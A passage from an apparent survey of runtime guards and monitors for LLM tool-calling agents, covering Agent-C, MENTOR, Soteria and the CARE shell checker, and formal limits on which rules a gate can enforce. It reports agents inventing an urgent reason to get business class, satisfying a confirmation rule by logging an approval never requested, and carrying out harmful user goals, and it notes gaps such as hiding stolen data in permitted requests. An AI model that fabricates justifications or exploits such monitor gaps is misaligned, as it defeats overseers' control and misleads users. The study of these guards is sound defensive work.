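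Substitution is already available in commercial software. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a function that runs before each tool call and can allow it, deny it with a reason or modify its arguments. LeanGuard's search for a nearby permitted call could supply such modifications. The application has to tell the model about the change, though. Otherwise, if the application redirects the refund to the credit card, the model may tell the customer to look in her PayPal account.

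A program can also discard the forbidden call and have the model write another. This retry is harmless because the first call never ran, whereas ToolGate's retries could pay a refund twice.

### Agent-C: rules and solver

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues used in the PayPal test, has the model write another call. Its main rule forms are "before" and "after". A "before" rule names a call, a condition on it, an earlier call that it requires, and a condition that links the two. With simplified names, R1 looks like this:

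```
before(
  read_order(o), True,
  find_user,
  result(find_user) = owner(o)
)
```

Here `True` means the rule covers every order. Agent-C reads `owner(o)` from the shop's database through a function that the tool's developer supplies. An "after" rule has the same four parts but requires a later call, so it can express R4.

Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, in which formulas can quantify over the positions in a trace. In simplified form, R1 and R4 become:

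```
R1:  ∀t ( call(t) = read_order
          → ∃t′ < t ( call(t′) = find_user ∧ result(t′) = owner(order(t)) ) )

R4:  ∀t ( call(t) = refund
          → ∃t′ > t ( call(t′) = confirm ∧ order(t′) = order(t) ) )
```

A second formula records the calls so far, including the proposed one, and places no limits on later calls. A logic solver then checks whether both formulas can be true together, meaning that some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. If the agent reads an order before the lookup, no continuation can add an earlier lookup, so the solver finds a contradiction. A refund passes under R4 because the confirmation can still follow.

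When the model tries to end the run, Agent-C adds an end marker after which no more calls can occur. If the run contains a refund without a confirmation email, it violates R4 and ends with an error status. Agent-C cannot require the email to succeed, because its rules cannot refer to the results of future calls. An attempt to send the email therefore satisfies R4 even if the mail server rejects it.

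### Agent-C: erasing and resampling

With an open-weight model, Agent-C works while the model is writing:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C erases it and the model writes it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the stored data that the rules refer to.
3. It adds the call to the trace and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a compliant continuation, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C erases the whole call and the model tries again, with a penalty on the text it has just written. The published algorithm also rejects the call if the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer.
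5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the conversation.

In one retail task, a customer gave his name, zip code and order number and asked to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, immediately wrote a call to read the order, and Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the model looked the customer up by name and zip code, and it later completed the exchange.

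Backtracking, which erases part of the output, saves work because the model does not have to process the conversation again. Closed models don't support it, so for them Agent-C resamples, discarding the entire reply and sending the request again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B. With backtracking, it completed 42.1% of the retail tasks and wrote an average of 359 tokens per request, compared with 36.5% and 600 tokens with resampling. Conformance was 100% in both cases.

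The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. A repeated request then tends to produce the same call, so when the model changes its call, the error message in step 5 is probably much of the reason. If so, Agent-C with a closed model works much like a gate that refuses a call and explains why.

Xiao and colleagues contrast Agent-C with their own automaton, which they build in advance and run without a solver. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, runs averaged 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

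### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks three times. In the table, "success" means the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completed it without a violation. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
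| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

The gains in success are small for the two closed models, and Sonnet's gain on the airline tasks is less than one task in 50. The measure also favors any guard, because it counts as a failure when an unguarded agent completes a task but breaks a rule. A cautious reading is that Agent-C removed the violations without visibly reducing the number of completed tasks.

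The researchers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the user pursues a harmful goal that the rules forbid, such as canceling a stranger's order. On the retail tasks, Sonnet without Agent-C obeyed the rules in only 24% of runs and carried out the harmful goal in 29%. GPT-5 without Agent-C obeyed the rules in 71% and carried out the harmful goal in 4%. With Agent-C, no harmful goal succeeded.

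The gains are much larger for the open models. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks and 39.3% of airline tasks with Agent-C, compared with 29.4% and 26.7% with AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B, however, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues did not test AgentSpec or DynaGuard on the closed models, reasoning that neither can guarantee conformance.

AgentSpec's conformance of around 80% is odd because a gate that applies fixed rules should never let through a call they forbid. The AgentSpec version of the rules was probably weaker. In one run, it allowed an identified customer's agent to request somebody else's order because no rule compared the customer with the order's owner. An AgentSpec predicate could have made that comparison, so the experiment's results reflect the difference between the two sets of rules more than the difference between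 the two ways of enforcing them.

### MENTOR: unsafe and progressing calls

Agent-C tells the model why a call failed but leaves it to find a better one. MENTOR works out a permitted next call and suggests it. Its software first translates the manual into LTLf rules about order and separate constraints on arguments. The running example is a company's travel manual:

- P1: Check the distance before any booking.
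- P2: Book no flight for a distance below 500 km.
- P3: Book business class only if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

A user requests a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The request creates a duty to eventually complete some booking for this route.

MENTOR turns the rules about order into a game on a finite graph. The agent moves by choosing a call, and the environment moves by choosing the result. Each position represents what the rules still require from the rest of the run. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A call is progressing if it brings an open duty closer to completion. For the Toronto trip, the rules give these markings, where `done` is the call that ends the job:

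| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing call |
|---|---|---|
| distance unknown | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
| below 500 km, nothing booked | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| 500 km or more, nothing booked | `done` | `book_flight` |
| 500 km or more, flight confirmed | none | `done` |

The agent may also make safe calls that achieve nothing, such as checking the distance twice. MENTOR runs them and adds a reminder of the open duty. If the airline rejects a booking, the duty stays open, because only a confirmed booking fulfills it. Agent-C's "after" rules cannot distinguish a rejected booking from a confirmed one.

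In the example, the run goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes P1 and suggests `check_distance` for Toronto and Chicago.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and MENTOR blocks this for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km.
4. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. The graph marks `book_flight` as progressing, but the arguments violate P3, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests economy class.
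5. The agent books economy, the airline confirms, and `done` becomes available.

For the repair in step 4, MENTOR treats the arguments as unknowns and has a solver find values that satisfy

origin = Toronto ∧ destination = Chicago ∧ (class ≠ business ∨ B),

where B is true if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. B is false here, so the class must be something other than business. As printed, the formula would also permit first class, so another rule or the tool's schema would have to exclude it. MENTOR only suggests the repaired call, and the agent still has to make it.

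The value of B depends on what the user wrote. A second language model, the labeler, turns the request into structured data before the first call and later does the same for plain-text tool results. In the experiments, unguarded agents often made up an urgent need when the booking tool replied that business class required one. MENTOR accepted only a reason from the original request, and it blocked an invented one in the one run where its agent tried this.

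### Advice as text or as probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's result, which works with any model. With an open-weight model, it can also change the probabilities of the next token v:

- p′(v) = 0 if v can lead only to unsafe calls
- p′(v) = p(v) + 0.5 · b if v belongs to a progressing call
- p′(v) = p(v) otherwise

MENTOR then rescales the results to sum to 1. The counter b starts at 1 and increases by 1 at each step where the agent ignores the progressing call.

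Suppose the distance is still unknown and the model gives 70% to "book", 20% to "check", 5% to "done" and 5% to the name of some harmless tool. MENTOR sets "book" and "done" to zero and raises "check" to 70%. After rescaling, "check" has a probability of 70/75, or 93%. If the distance is then found to be below 500 km, `book_flight` is forbidden but `book_train` is not. Both names begin with "book", so MENTOR leaves "book" available and blocks `book_flight` where the two names diverge.

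It handles each argument separately, so the model can still combine individually acceptable values in a forbidden way. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call.

Written advice helps only if the model acts on it. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to check the inventory and then give suitable food to a patient with low magnesium. It tried to give him milk without checking. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the inventory check, but the model repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. When the model's probabilities were changed instead, it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave him that.

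### MENTOR's results

The researchers ran every task in three benchmarks five times. The largest benchmark, MANTRA, has 191 tasks in four domains: company operations, a fictional clinic, and versions of τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. The table shows the average single-run success rate with Qwen3-8B.

| Guard | Operations | Clinic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
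| DynaGuard | 34% | 47% | 31% | 37% |
| Progent | 66% | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 71% | 54% | 47% | 51% |
| MENTOR, text | 80% | 78% | 53% | 75% |
| MENTOR, probabilities | 70% | 68% | 57% | 70% |

AgentSpec's rules in this comparison came from MENTOR's own translation process, which makes it fairer than the τ-bench comparison. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, MENTOR's lead shrank, and AgentSpec was ahead on operations (84% against 79%) and marginally ahead on retail. Advice probably helps less when a model can recover from a refusal without it.

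A stricter measure counts a task only if all five runs succeed. By that measure, text advice raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% on the airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 55% to 64% on airline and from 23% to 26% on retail. On AgentOrca, a benchmark of bank and healthcare procedures, Llama 3.1 8B without a guard solved no task in all five runs. With text advice, it solved 76% of the bank tasks and 85% of the healthcare tasks. Text advice worked better than changing probabilities for every model on AgentOrca, so the magnesium case is not typical of small models.

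The researchers left the third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results after finding a flaw in its scoring. The scoring program does not check the arguments of tool calls, and the simulated registration tool returns the correct answer whatever the agent enters. Among the patient-intake runs scored as successful, 68% of those by unguarded Qwen3-8B contained a registration that contradicted the agent's own lookups, compared with none of those with text advice from MENTOR.

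### A route checked in advance

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan with branches for different tool results, and before any tool runs, a program verifier checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. In the paper's example, the verifier rejects a plan for canceling a flight reservation because the plan does not check whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

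During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. The agent may depart from the plan, so a gate still checks each call. If the gate refuses a call, the agent can look for another branch. If a tool's result violates the tool's postcondition, Soteria stops the run, because the verifier relied on a false description of the tool.

On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria raised task success by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best rival method. Those figures combine the benefit of having a plan with the benefit of recovering from refusals.

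### What "100% conformance" means

Agent-C's 100% score follows from its design. It runs a call only if the trace can still satisfy the rules, so a run that ends normally cannot have broken them. A gate that blocked every call would also score 100% on rules like R1 and R2, so the success rates are more informative. The guarantee depends on the written rules, correct readings of the state and the gate having access to all relevant information.

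The rules can be weaker than the manual. τ-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace, and their rule for cancellations requires such a record for the same order. The agent itself calls this tool and the rule does not check what the customer wrote, so an agent can satisfy the rule by recording an approval it never asked for.

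Soteria also reports 100% conformance to rules that a language model drafted and the researchers corrected by hand. They went through the manual to make sure they had covered every enforceable rule about calls that change data. That check would not reveal a missing rule about reading data, such as R1.

An agent can make a mistake without breaking any rule. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes code edits that violate no policy and satisfy every rule about the order of calls, but that the agent makes before it has established that the change is needed.

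These methods also depend on reading the state correctly. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which is false in any shop with two conversations open at once. MENTOR depends on its labeler. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the clinic tasks. With five open models that had no special training for labeling, the figure was between 2% and 7%, worse than with no gate. A small model trained to label reached 68%. The choice of labeler made little difference on the retail tasks.

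The gate must also check everything the rules cover. LeanGuard, Sapien, Agent-C and MENTOR check only tool calls, so they would miss a false promise of a refund. Agent-C's proof covers only runs that end normally, not those that end with the error status because a duty is unmet. Similarly, MENTOR stops blocking `done` after a preset number of calls (25 on MANTRA), even if a required booking is still missing.

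The MENTOR paper lists several limitations. Translating the manual requires a strong language model, and the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, especially where the manual is ambiguous. The labeler makes the gate less predictable. Developers must rebuild the probability method for each model's tool-call format, and mistakes in doing so can make the agent perform worse.

The researchers also consider MENTOR unsuitable for work that involves talking to people, because it cannot check what the agent writes to them. The Toronto trip suggests another problem. The traveler asked for business class, but the agent cannot finish until it has booked something, so it buys an economy ticket without asking whether she still wants to go.

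## Which rules a gate can enforce

MENTOR can stop an agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding, but it cannot make the agent perform the duty. Better software would not remove this limit. The rules a monitor can enforce depend on what it can do to the program it watches, and computer scientists worked out much of this relationship long before language-model agents existed.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

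In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that see each step of a program just before it happens and can intervene only by ending the program. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the steps of a single execution so far. If those steps break the rule, the monitor has to end the program at once, even if the next step would have brought the execution back into compliance, because the program might halt before taking that step. To reject a bad execution at all, it must do so after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

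Schneider's example from electronic commerce resembles R4, the rule that a confirmation email eventually follows every refund. In his example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this by blocking every other action, but the seller can still stop without providing the service. After a refund, a gate could likewise block every call except the confirmation email, but the agent could still make no more calls and never send it.

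A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the shop gives R4 a deadline of ten minutes. The rule is now a safety property, because no later email can repair a missed deadline. But the rule is broken when the ten minutes run out, and a monitor cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Their monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "answer every request within three time units", because the passing of time breaks that rule.

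A gate inside the application cannot reliably block individual web searches that run on Anthropic's servers, because the application usually learns of them too late to stop them. "Never search the web for a customer's name" is a safety property, but the gate can enforce it only by withholding the search tool.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave the monitor more power. Their edit automaton can suppress an action and insert actions of its own, so it can hold an action back and release it later. Under R4, it would work like this:

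1. The agent calls `refund`. The monitor reports success but issues no money.
2. The agent reads another order. The monitor holds this call back too, to preserve the sequence.
3. The agent sends the confirmation. The monitor now releases all three calls in their original order.

If the agent never confirms, no money moves and R4 still holds. The monitor is sound (everything it releases satisfies the rule) and transparent (it leaves compliant runs unchanged).

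Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "renewal property" that a program can check and that the empty run satisfies. In a renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. The simple version of R4 qualifies because one confirmation settles all earlier refunds. The corrected version, which matches each email to a refund by its reference number, does not. An agent might always issue the next refund before confirming the last one:

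refund 1, refund 2, confirm 1, refund 3, confirm 2, refund 4, confirm 3, …

Suppose a rule says that every refund must eventually be followed by an email, and a monitor holds back an agent's actions until no refund is waiting for its email. If refunds overlap so that one is always waiting, the monitor never releases anything, even though every refund would get its email. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. The problem disappears if every run ends, but the monitor might still hold back a whole day's refunds until the last email.

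The pretense in steps 1 and 2 is a more serious difficulty. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot fake an action that needs the outside world, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply. An agent chooses its next call based on the results of earlier ones, so in step 2 it needs the real order. In *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, Reddy (2009) analyzed monitors that must return a result for every action. Such monitors can still enforce some liveness properties, so having to return results does not by itself limit a monitor to enforcing safety properties.

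### The theorem for agents

Ray assumes that tool calls leave no room for holding back and releasing. The theorem has three main premises:

- The gate decides before each call runs, and nothing can undo a call that has run.
- The gate never blocks or alters a call in a compliant run.
- Every predicate in the policy gets the correct answer.

Under these premises, a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognize traces that have not yet broken it. (The policy must also allow at least one run.)

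One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the policy's automaton alongside the agent and blocks any call that would lead to a forbidden state. This gate prevents every violation and never blocks a call in a compliant run.

The other half shows why a gate can't enforce any other kind of rule. Suppose a gate could enforce R4, and an agent refunds $54 and then reads orders forever. At the first call, the gate has only the refund to check. A compliant agent could make the same refund and send the email next, and the gate must not interfere with that agent, so it has to allow the refund. The next call reads an order. The gate has to allow this too, because a compliant agent could refund, read one order and then send the email. The same argument applies at every later step, so the gate allows the whole run, even though the run breaks R4.

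The argument applies to any rule that is not a safety property, because such a rule always has a violating run that, at every point, could still be continued into a compliant one. The argument fails for R2, which restricts where a refund may go. No compliant run includes a refund to the wrong card, so the gate can block the first such call.

The same limit applies to more sophisticated gates. A gate that replaced the refund with a different call would alter the compliant run. A gate that decides partly by chance must still let compliant runs through with certainty, so the argument applies to it too. Ray also finds that predicting violations from past runs does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

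### Giving up a premise

A shop that wants R4 has to give up one of these assumptions, and some are cheaper to give up than others.

It could make refunds reversible by holding the money in escrow until the email goes out. The gate then has the edit automaton's power over this tool, and it can truthfully tell the agent that the refund is pending. But the email now announces a payment that has not happened, and if the payment company rejects the refund, the customer has a false confirmation. Escrow also does not help with calls that nobody can delay or recall. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) classifies actions by how much control the monitor has over each, which suits an agent whose refunds can be delayed but whose emails cannot be recalled.

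The shop could instead accept some interference with compliant runs. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter safety property also enforces the original rule. Banning all refunds, for example, would satisfy R4. A milder rule would allow at most three other calls between a refund and its email, and the gate would block the fourth. This would obstruct an agent that meant to send the email on its fifth call after the refund, and an agent that stopped right after the refund would still leave the customer without an email.

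MENTOR treats the end of a run as a call. Under this treatment, the rule becomes "do not finish while a refund lacks its email". This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it without changing compliant runs. The gate guarantees that no run ends normally with an unconfirmed refund, but a run can still crash, exhaust its budget or go on forever without sending the email.

The best solution for R4 is probably to make the application, not the agent, responsible for confirmation emails. When the run ends, the application checks for unconfirmed refunds and sends any missing emails. AgentSpec's end-of-task trigger and fixed actions could do this. Compliant runs don't change, and the rule then depends on the application and the mail server instead of on a language model. This works because a confirmation email is easy to write from a template, so it would not work for a duty such as "eventually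 solve the customer's problem".

Under Ray's original premises, the shop's five rules sort as follows:

| Rule | Type | Can a gate enforce it? | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: identify before reading | safety | yes | the identified customer and the order's owner |
| R2: refund destination | safety | yes | correct payment and gift-card records |
| R3: $200 a day | safety | yes | a counter for each customer and day, and a trusted clock |
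| R4: confirmation email | liveness | no | a refund it can hold back, or control over how the run ends |
| R5: no private data sent outside | safety | only if the judge is right | a correct reading of every email |

The shop can check the enforceable rules, R1, R2 and R3, with separate monitors instead of one large program. Schneider showed that monitors working in tandem enforce all of their rules together.

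### R5 and the judge's errors

R5 is formally a safety property, but in practice the gate can act only on a judge's verdict. A typical judge gives each email a risk score, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of violations that get through) but raises the false-block rate (the share of harmless emails that are blocked).

The information available to a gate determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate. Ray derives this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The best rule compares how likely the evidence is if the email is a violation with how likely it is if the email is harmless. No combination of judges that see the same evidence can beat this rule. A better judge can get closer to the limit, but lowering the limit requires more information.

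One of Ray's experiments shows how much a judge's information can matter. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user and the instruction behind the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the calls could not have told them apart. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

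Ray also had 23 judges score 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The chance that a judge rated a random attacker's goal as riskier than a random user request ranged from 66% to 86%. For Gemma 2 9B, which scored 81%, a threshold chosen to miss at most 10% of the attackers' goals missed about 1% and blocked 78% of the harmless requests. The test was hard because the items were bare instructions without any context. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% limit missed 6% of the violations and blocked 3% of the harmless calls. Current frontier models would probably do better on both sets, but catching more violations would still mean blocking more harmless requests.

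Small miss rates add up over a run. If the judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of H violations gets through is

R = 1 − (1 − β)^H

For a run with 20 attempted violations:

| Miss rate per violation | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 64.2% |

An agent that tries to leak data 20 times in a row is an extreme case. If each of the 20 steps has only a 5% chance of being a violation, a judge with a 5% miss rate has a 4.9% chance of letting at least one violation through. Independence is also a strong assumption. A judge that fails to recognize one description of an illness will probably fail on the same description later, so the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would be closer to 5% than to the 64% expected with independent errors. False blocks also add up. If they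 are independent, a false-block rate of 3% interrupts 46% of runs that send 20 harmless emails.

A shop that wants to guarantee a risk below 5% for a 20-step run, however the errors are correlated, has to hold the miss rate per step to 5%/20 = 0.25%. Ray's method sets the threshold from a sample of known violations, and at this target it needs at least 399 of them. With fewer, it blocks everything. Setting the threshold from whole recorded runs avoids the division by 20. Either way, the guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the sample, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

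Recorded runs also cannot show how much a gate will have to intervene. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate. After the gate blocks an action, one agent gives up and the other tries a new violation, so the second needs more intervention. Reruns with a live gate confirmed that blocking changes what agents attempt next.

R5 may also be weaker than what the shop wants. It covers only whether each email contains private data, but the shop may want to prevent outsiders from learning from its emails who is ill. For example, an agent might offer a phone call only to customers whose files mention an illness. Each email is harmless by itself, and the leak shows only when the email is compared with those that other customers would have received. Schneider calls rules against such leaks information-flow policies and shows that they are not properties of single executions. A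 monitor can at best enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to open medical notes before it writes to anyone.

### Whether a rule ever applies

Before deploying a policy, its author wants to know whether each rule can ever block anything. A rule that can never apply usually contains a mistake, such as a condition that requires a total to be both above $200 and below $100.

For a sufficiently rich policy language, no program can answer this question in every case. Ray proves this for rules with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, which are enough to simulate any computer program. An author can therefore write a rule that runs one step of a program at each tool call and forbids a call only when the program halts. Predicting whether the rule will ever forbid a call means deciding whether the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general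 method can do that. A gate can still enforce the rule, because it runs only one step per call.

Spending caps avoid the problem because their counters only go up and the rule compares each counter with a fixed amount. R3 shows how an analysis can work:

1. Every total above $200 has the same effect, so the analysis can treat all of them as one case. In whole dollars, this leaves 202 cases, from 0 to 200 and "more than 200".
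2. One customer's total never affects another's, so if any customer can reach the cap, a trace with a single customer shows it. The analysis needs only one counter, however many customers the shop has.
3. Each new day starts a new counter, so no counter ever has to go down.

Ray proves that the question is decidable for a class of such rules that includes caps, R1's requirement to identify the customer first, and revocations such as "send nothing after the user withdraws access". The analysis is in the complexity class PSPACE, so it needs a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time for large policies.

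Small additions to the language can break this guarantee. If rules can compare two growing counters, such as a customer's refunds and her purchases, the language can regain the full power of counters that go up and down. Policy designers might reasonably leave such comparisons out of the language and have the application supply the result as a predicate.

Basin and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide, again within PSPACE, whether any gate could enforce a rule written as a finite automaton. No algorithm can decide this for rules written as context-free grammars, which can describe arbitrarily deep nesting. R1 and the simple R4 both have small automata, so a policy compiler could warn an author that R4 is unenforceable before anyone relies on it.

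### Tools that run arbitrary programs

The effect of a call to `refund` is clear from the call itself, but the effect of a call to a tool that runs a Python script may not be. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers an agent that tests a client's websites for weaknesses. The agent may send at most 10,000 requests, all of which must be read requests to subdomains of example.com. It can acquire new tools during the work, so the client might want proof in advance that a new tool will never attempt anything forbidden.

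If the tools can be arbitrary programs, no method can always determine correctly whether a tool will attempt a forbidden action. The proof again uses the halting problem. A tool could run another program and attempt a forbidden action only when that program finishes. An analysis can still reject every tool it cannot show to be safe, but it will then reject some harmless ones.

Checking what the tool does while it runs remains easy. For each network request, file access or new process, David and colleagues' monitor checks that the target is in scope, the action is allowed and not expressly forbidden, the budget is sufficient, and any declared data goes to an authorized recipient. In their example, a page on example.com redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor blocks the request because the new address is out of scope, so it needs no rule for that particular redirect. The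 guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor, so the tools have to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no other way out. It also does not cover the content of permitted requests, so an agent could hide stolen data in a request to an allowed address.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no guardrail that inspects programs before they run can block every dangerous program and allow all others. They define a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as a known dangerous program. A list of forbidden programs fails because infinitely many programs compute the same function. A list of permitted tools fails once it includes an interpreter, a tool that executes code, because a dangerous program can then be given to the interpreter as input.

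The question is decidable in principle for real agents, because their memory and running time are limited, but the work required is still prohibitive. Franco and Gershenson show that a tester who can only observe an agent's responses must, in the worst case, try (B + 1)^L + L − 1 different contexts, where L is the number of entries the agent remembers and each entry is a whole number from 0 to B. With ten entries and ten possible values for each, this comes to 10,000,000,009 contexts. Even with the agent's full description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

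Certifying agents one at a time is also not enough. In one of Franco and Gershenson's constructions, one agent only sends a number and another runs a dangerous program when it receives that number, so each is harmless alone. In another, two agents each run a harmless half of a dangerous computation, and a monitor that observes only one of them detects no violation. A monitor that observes both can treat them as a single agent, which supports policies like FORGE's that track data from one agent to the next.

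The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper claims more than these results establish for a gate. Their guardrail has to determine what a program computes, whereas R1, R2 and R3 only concern which calls the agent makes and with what data. Franco and Gershenson also discuss weaker goals, such as limiting the probability of a dangerous request at each step, but consider the resulting guarantees either laborious to check or easy to cheat. For an agent that has to run code, checking the code's effects in a sandbox gives a firmer guarantee than judging the code beforehand. The shop's agent has fixed tools for customers, orders, refunds and email, so it avoids the problem unless somebody gives it an interpreter.

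## Shell commands and generated code

Most coding agents have a tool that runs shell commands. Like a tool that runs Python scripts, it accepts programs in a complete programming language, so you can't tell from its name what a call will do. A call to `run_shell` can rename a photo, install software or upload the customer database. A Sapien policy that permits `run_shell` therefore restricts little unless a predicate can determine what the command will do, and no method can determine this for every program.

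### The effect of a command

A command's effect consists of the files it changes, the processes it starts and the data it sends. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) writes the effect as Eff(s, σ), where s is the command's text and σ is the state in which it runs, including the files and inherited settings. Li's definition covers processes and lasting changes to files, but not the data sent, which a rule against leaks must also cover.

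Suppose an agent runs this command to back up a sales report:

```
cp "$REPORT" backup
```

The program `cp` copies a file, and the shell replaces `$REPORT` with the current value of that variable. If both directories below contain reports with these names, the same text can have five different effects:

| Current directory | `$REPORT` | `backup` is | Change to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/shop` | `may.txt` | an empty folder | creates `/shop/backup/may.txt` |
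| `/shop` | `may.txt` | a file | overwrites that file with the May report |
| `/shop` | `may.txt` | missing | creates a file named `backup` |
| `/shop` | `june.txt` | an empty folder | creates `/shop/backup/june.txt` |
| `/archive` | `may.txt` | an empty folder | creates `/archive/backup/may.txt` |

A rule against overwriting files should block the command only in the second case, but the text is no different there. Developers can apply such a rule in four places:

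| Where the rule applies | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The command's text | Fast, and nothing has happened yet | The state, and the contents of scripts |
| A predicted effect | Covers many possible states before the run | Programs that nobody has described |
| The operating system's view of the run | Covers actual effects, including those of scripts | The meaning of what the command writes |
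| Typed tools that replace the shell | Name and arguments reveal the effect | Tasks that need a tool nobody built |

### Checking the text

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a checker that decides from a command's text and limited information about paths, such as where a link leads. CARE handles each command in three stages:

1. It normalizes the text by removing wrappers, standardizing quotation marks and decoding simple encodings. It does not run anything.
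2. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of action, the paths involved, matches with 139 known risky patterns, and the structure of the command.
3. It combines the scores and allows the command, blocks it or treats it as doubtful.

The combined score is

score = 0.3 · action + 0.3 · path + 0.3 · pattern + 0.1 · structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it blocks the command if there is strong specific evidence, such as a write to a protected path. Otherwise it sends the command to a language-model judge. In one test, a command scored 0.6 for its action and 0 on everything else, for a total of 0.18. The judge blocked it because it would install a script to run later.

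The path score distinguishes reading from writing. For example, reading a system file to find the operating system's version is routine, but adding a line to a system-wide settings file is risky. Without this score, and with no judge, CARE's detection rate fell from 75.9% to 52.7%.

On 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands, the full system blocked 75.9% of the dangerous ones and 0.9% of the harmless ones, with an average delay of 2.3 milliseconds. It called the judge on only 23 commands. Without the judge, it blocked the same number of dangerous commands and the average delay fell to 0.34 milliseconds, but it blocked six harmless commands instead of three.

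Liu and colleagues calculate what these rates would mean if 1% of commands were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. CARE did worse on data from other sources, where it blocked 8% to 13% of harmless commands.

The judge made CARE less safe in another test, which used 600 attack commands written by a language model. In a sandbox without a guard, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. That share fell to 52.5% with CARE and to 37.3% with CARE without its judge. The model that wrote the attacks also served as the judge, which may explain why it approved so many of them.

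CARE checks each command separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several commands. It also doesn't inspect the scripts that a command runs, and the text `python report.py` is the same whether the script adds up refunds or deletes the records. Li points out that how a checker interprets a command can differ from what the shell does.

### Predicting the effect

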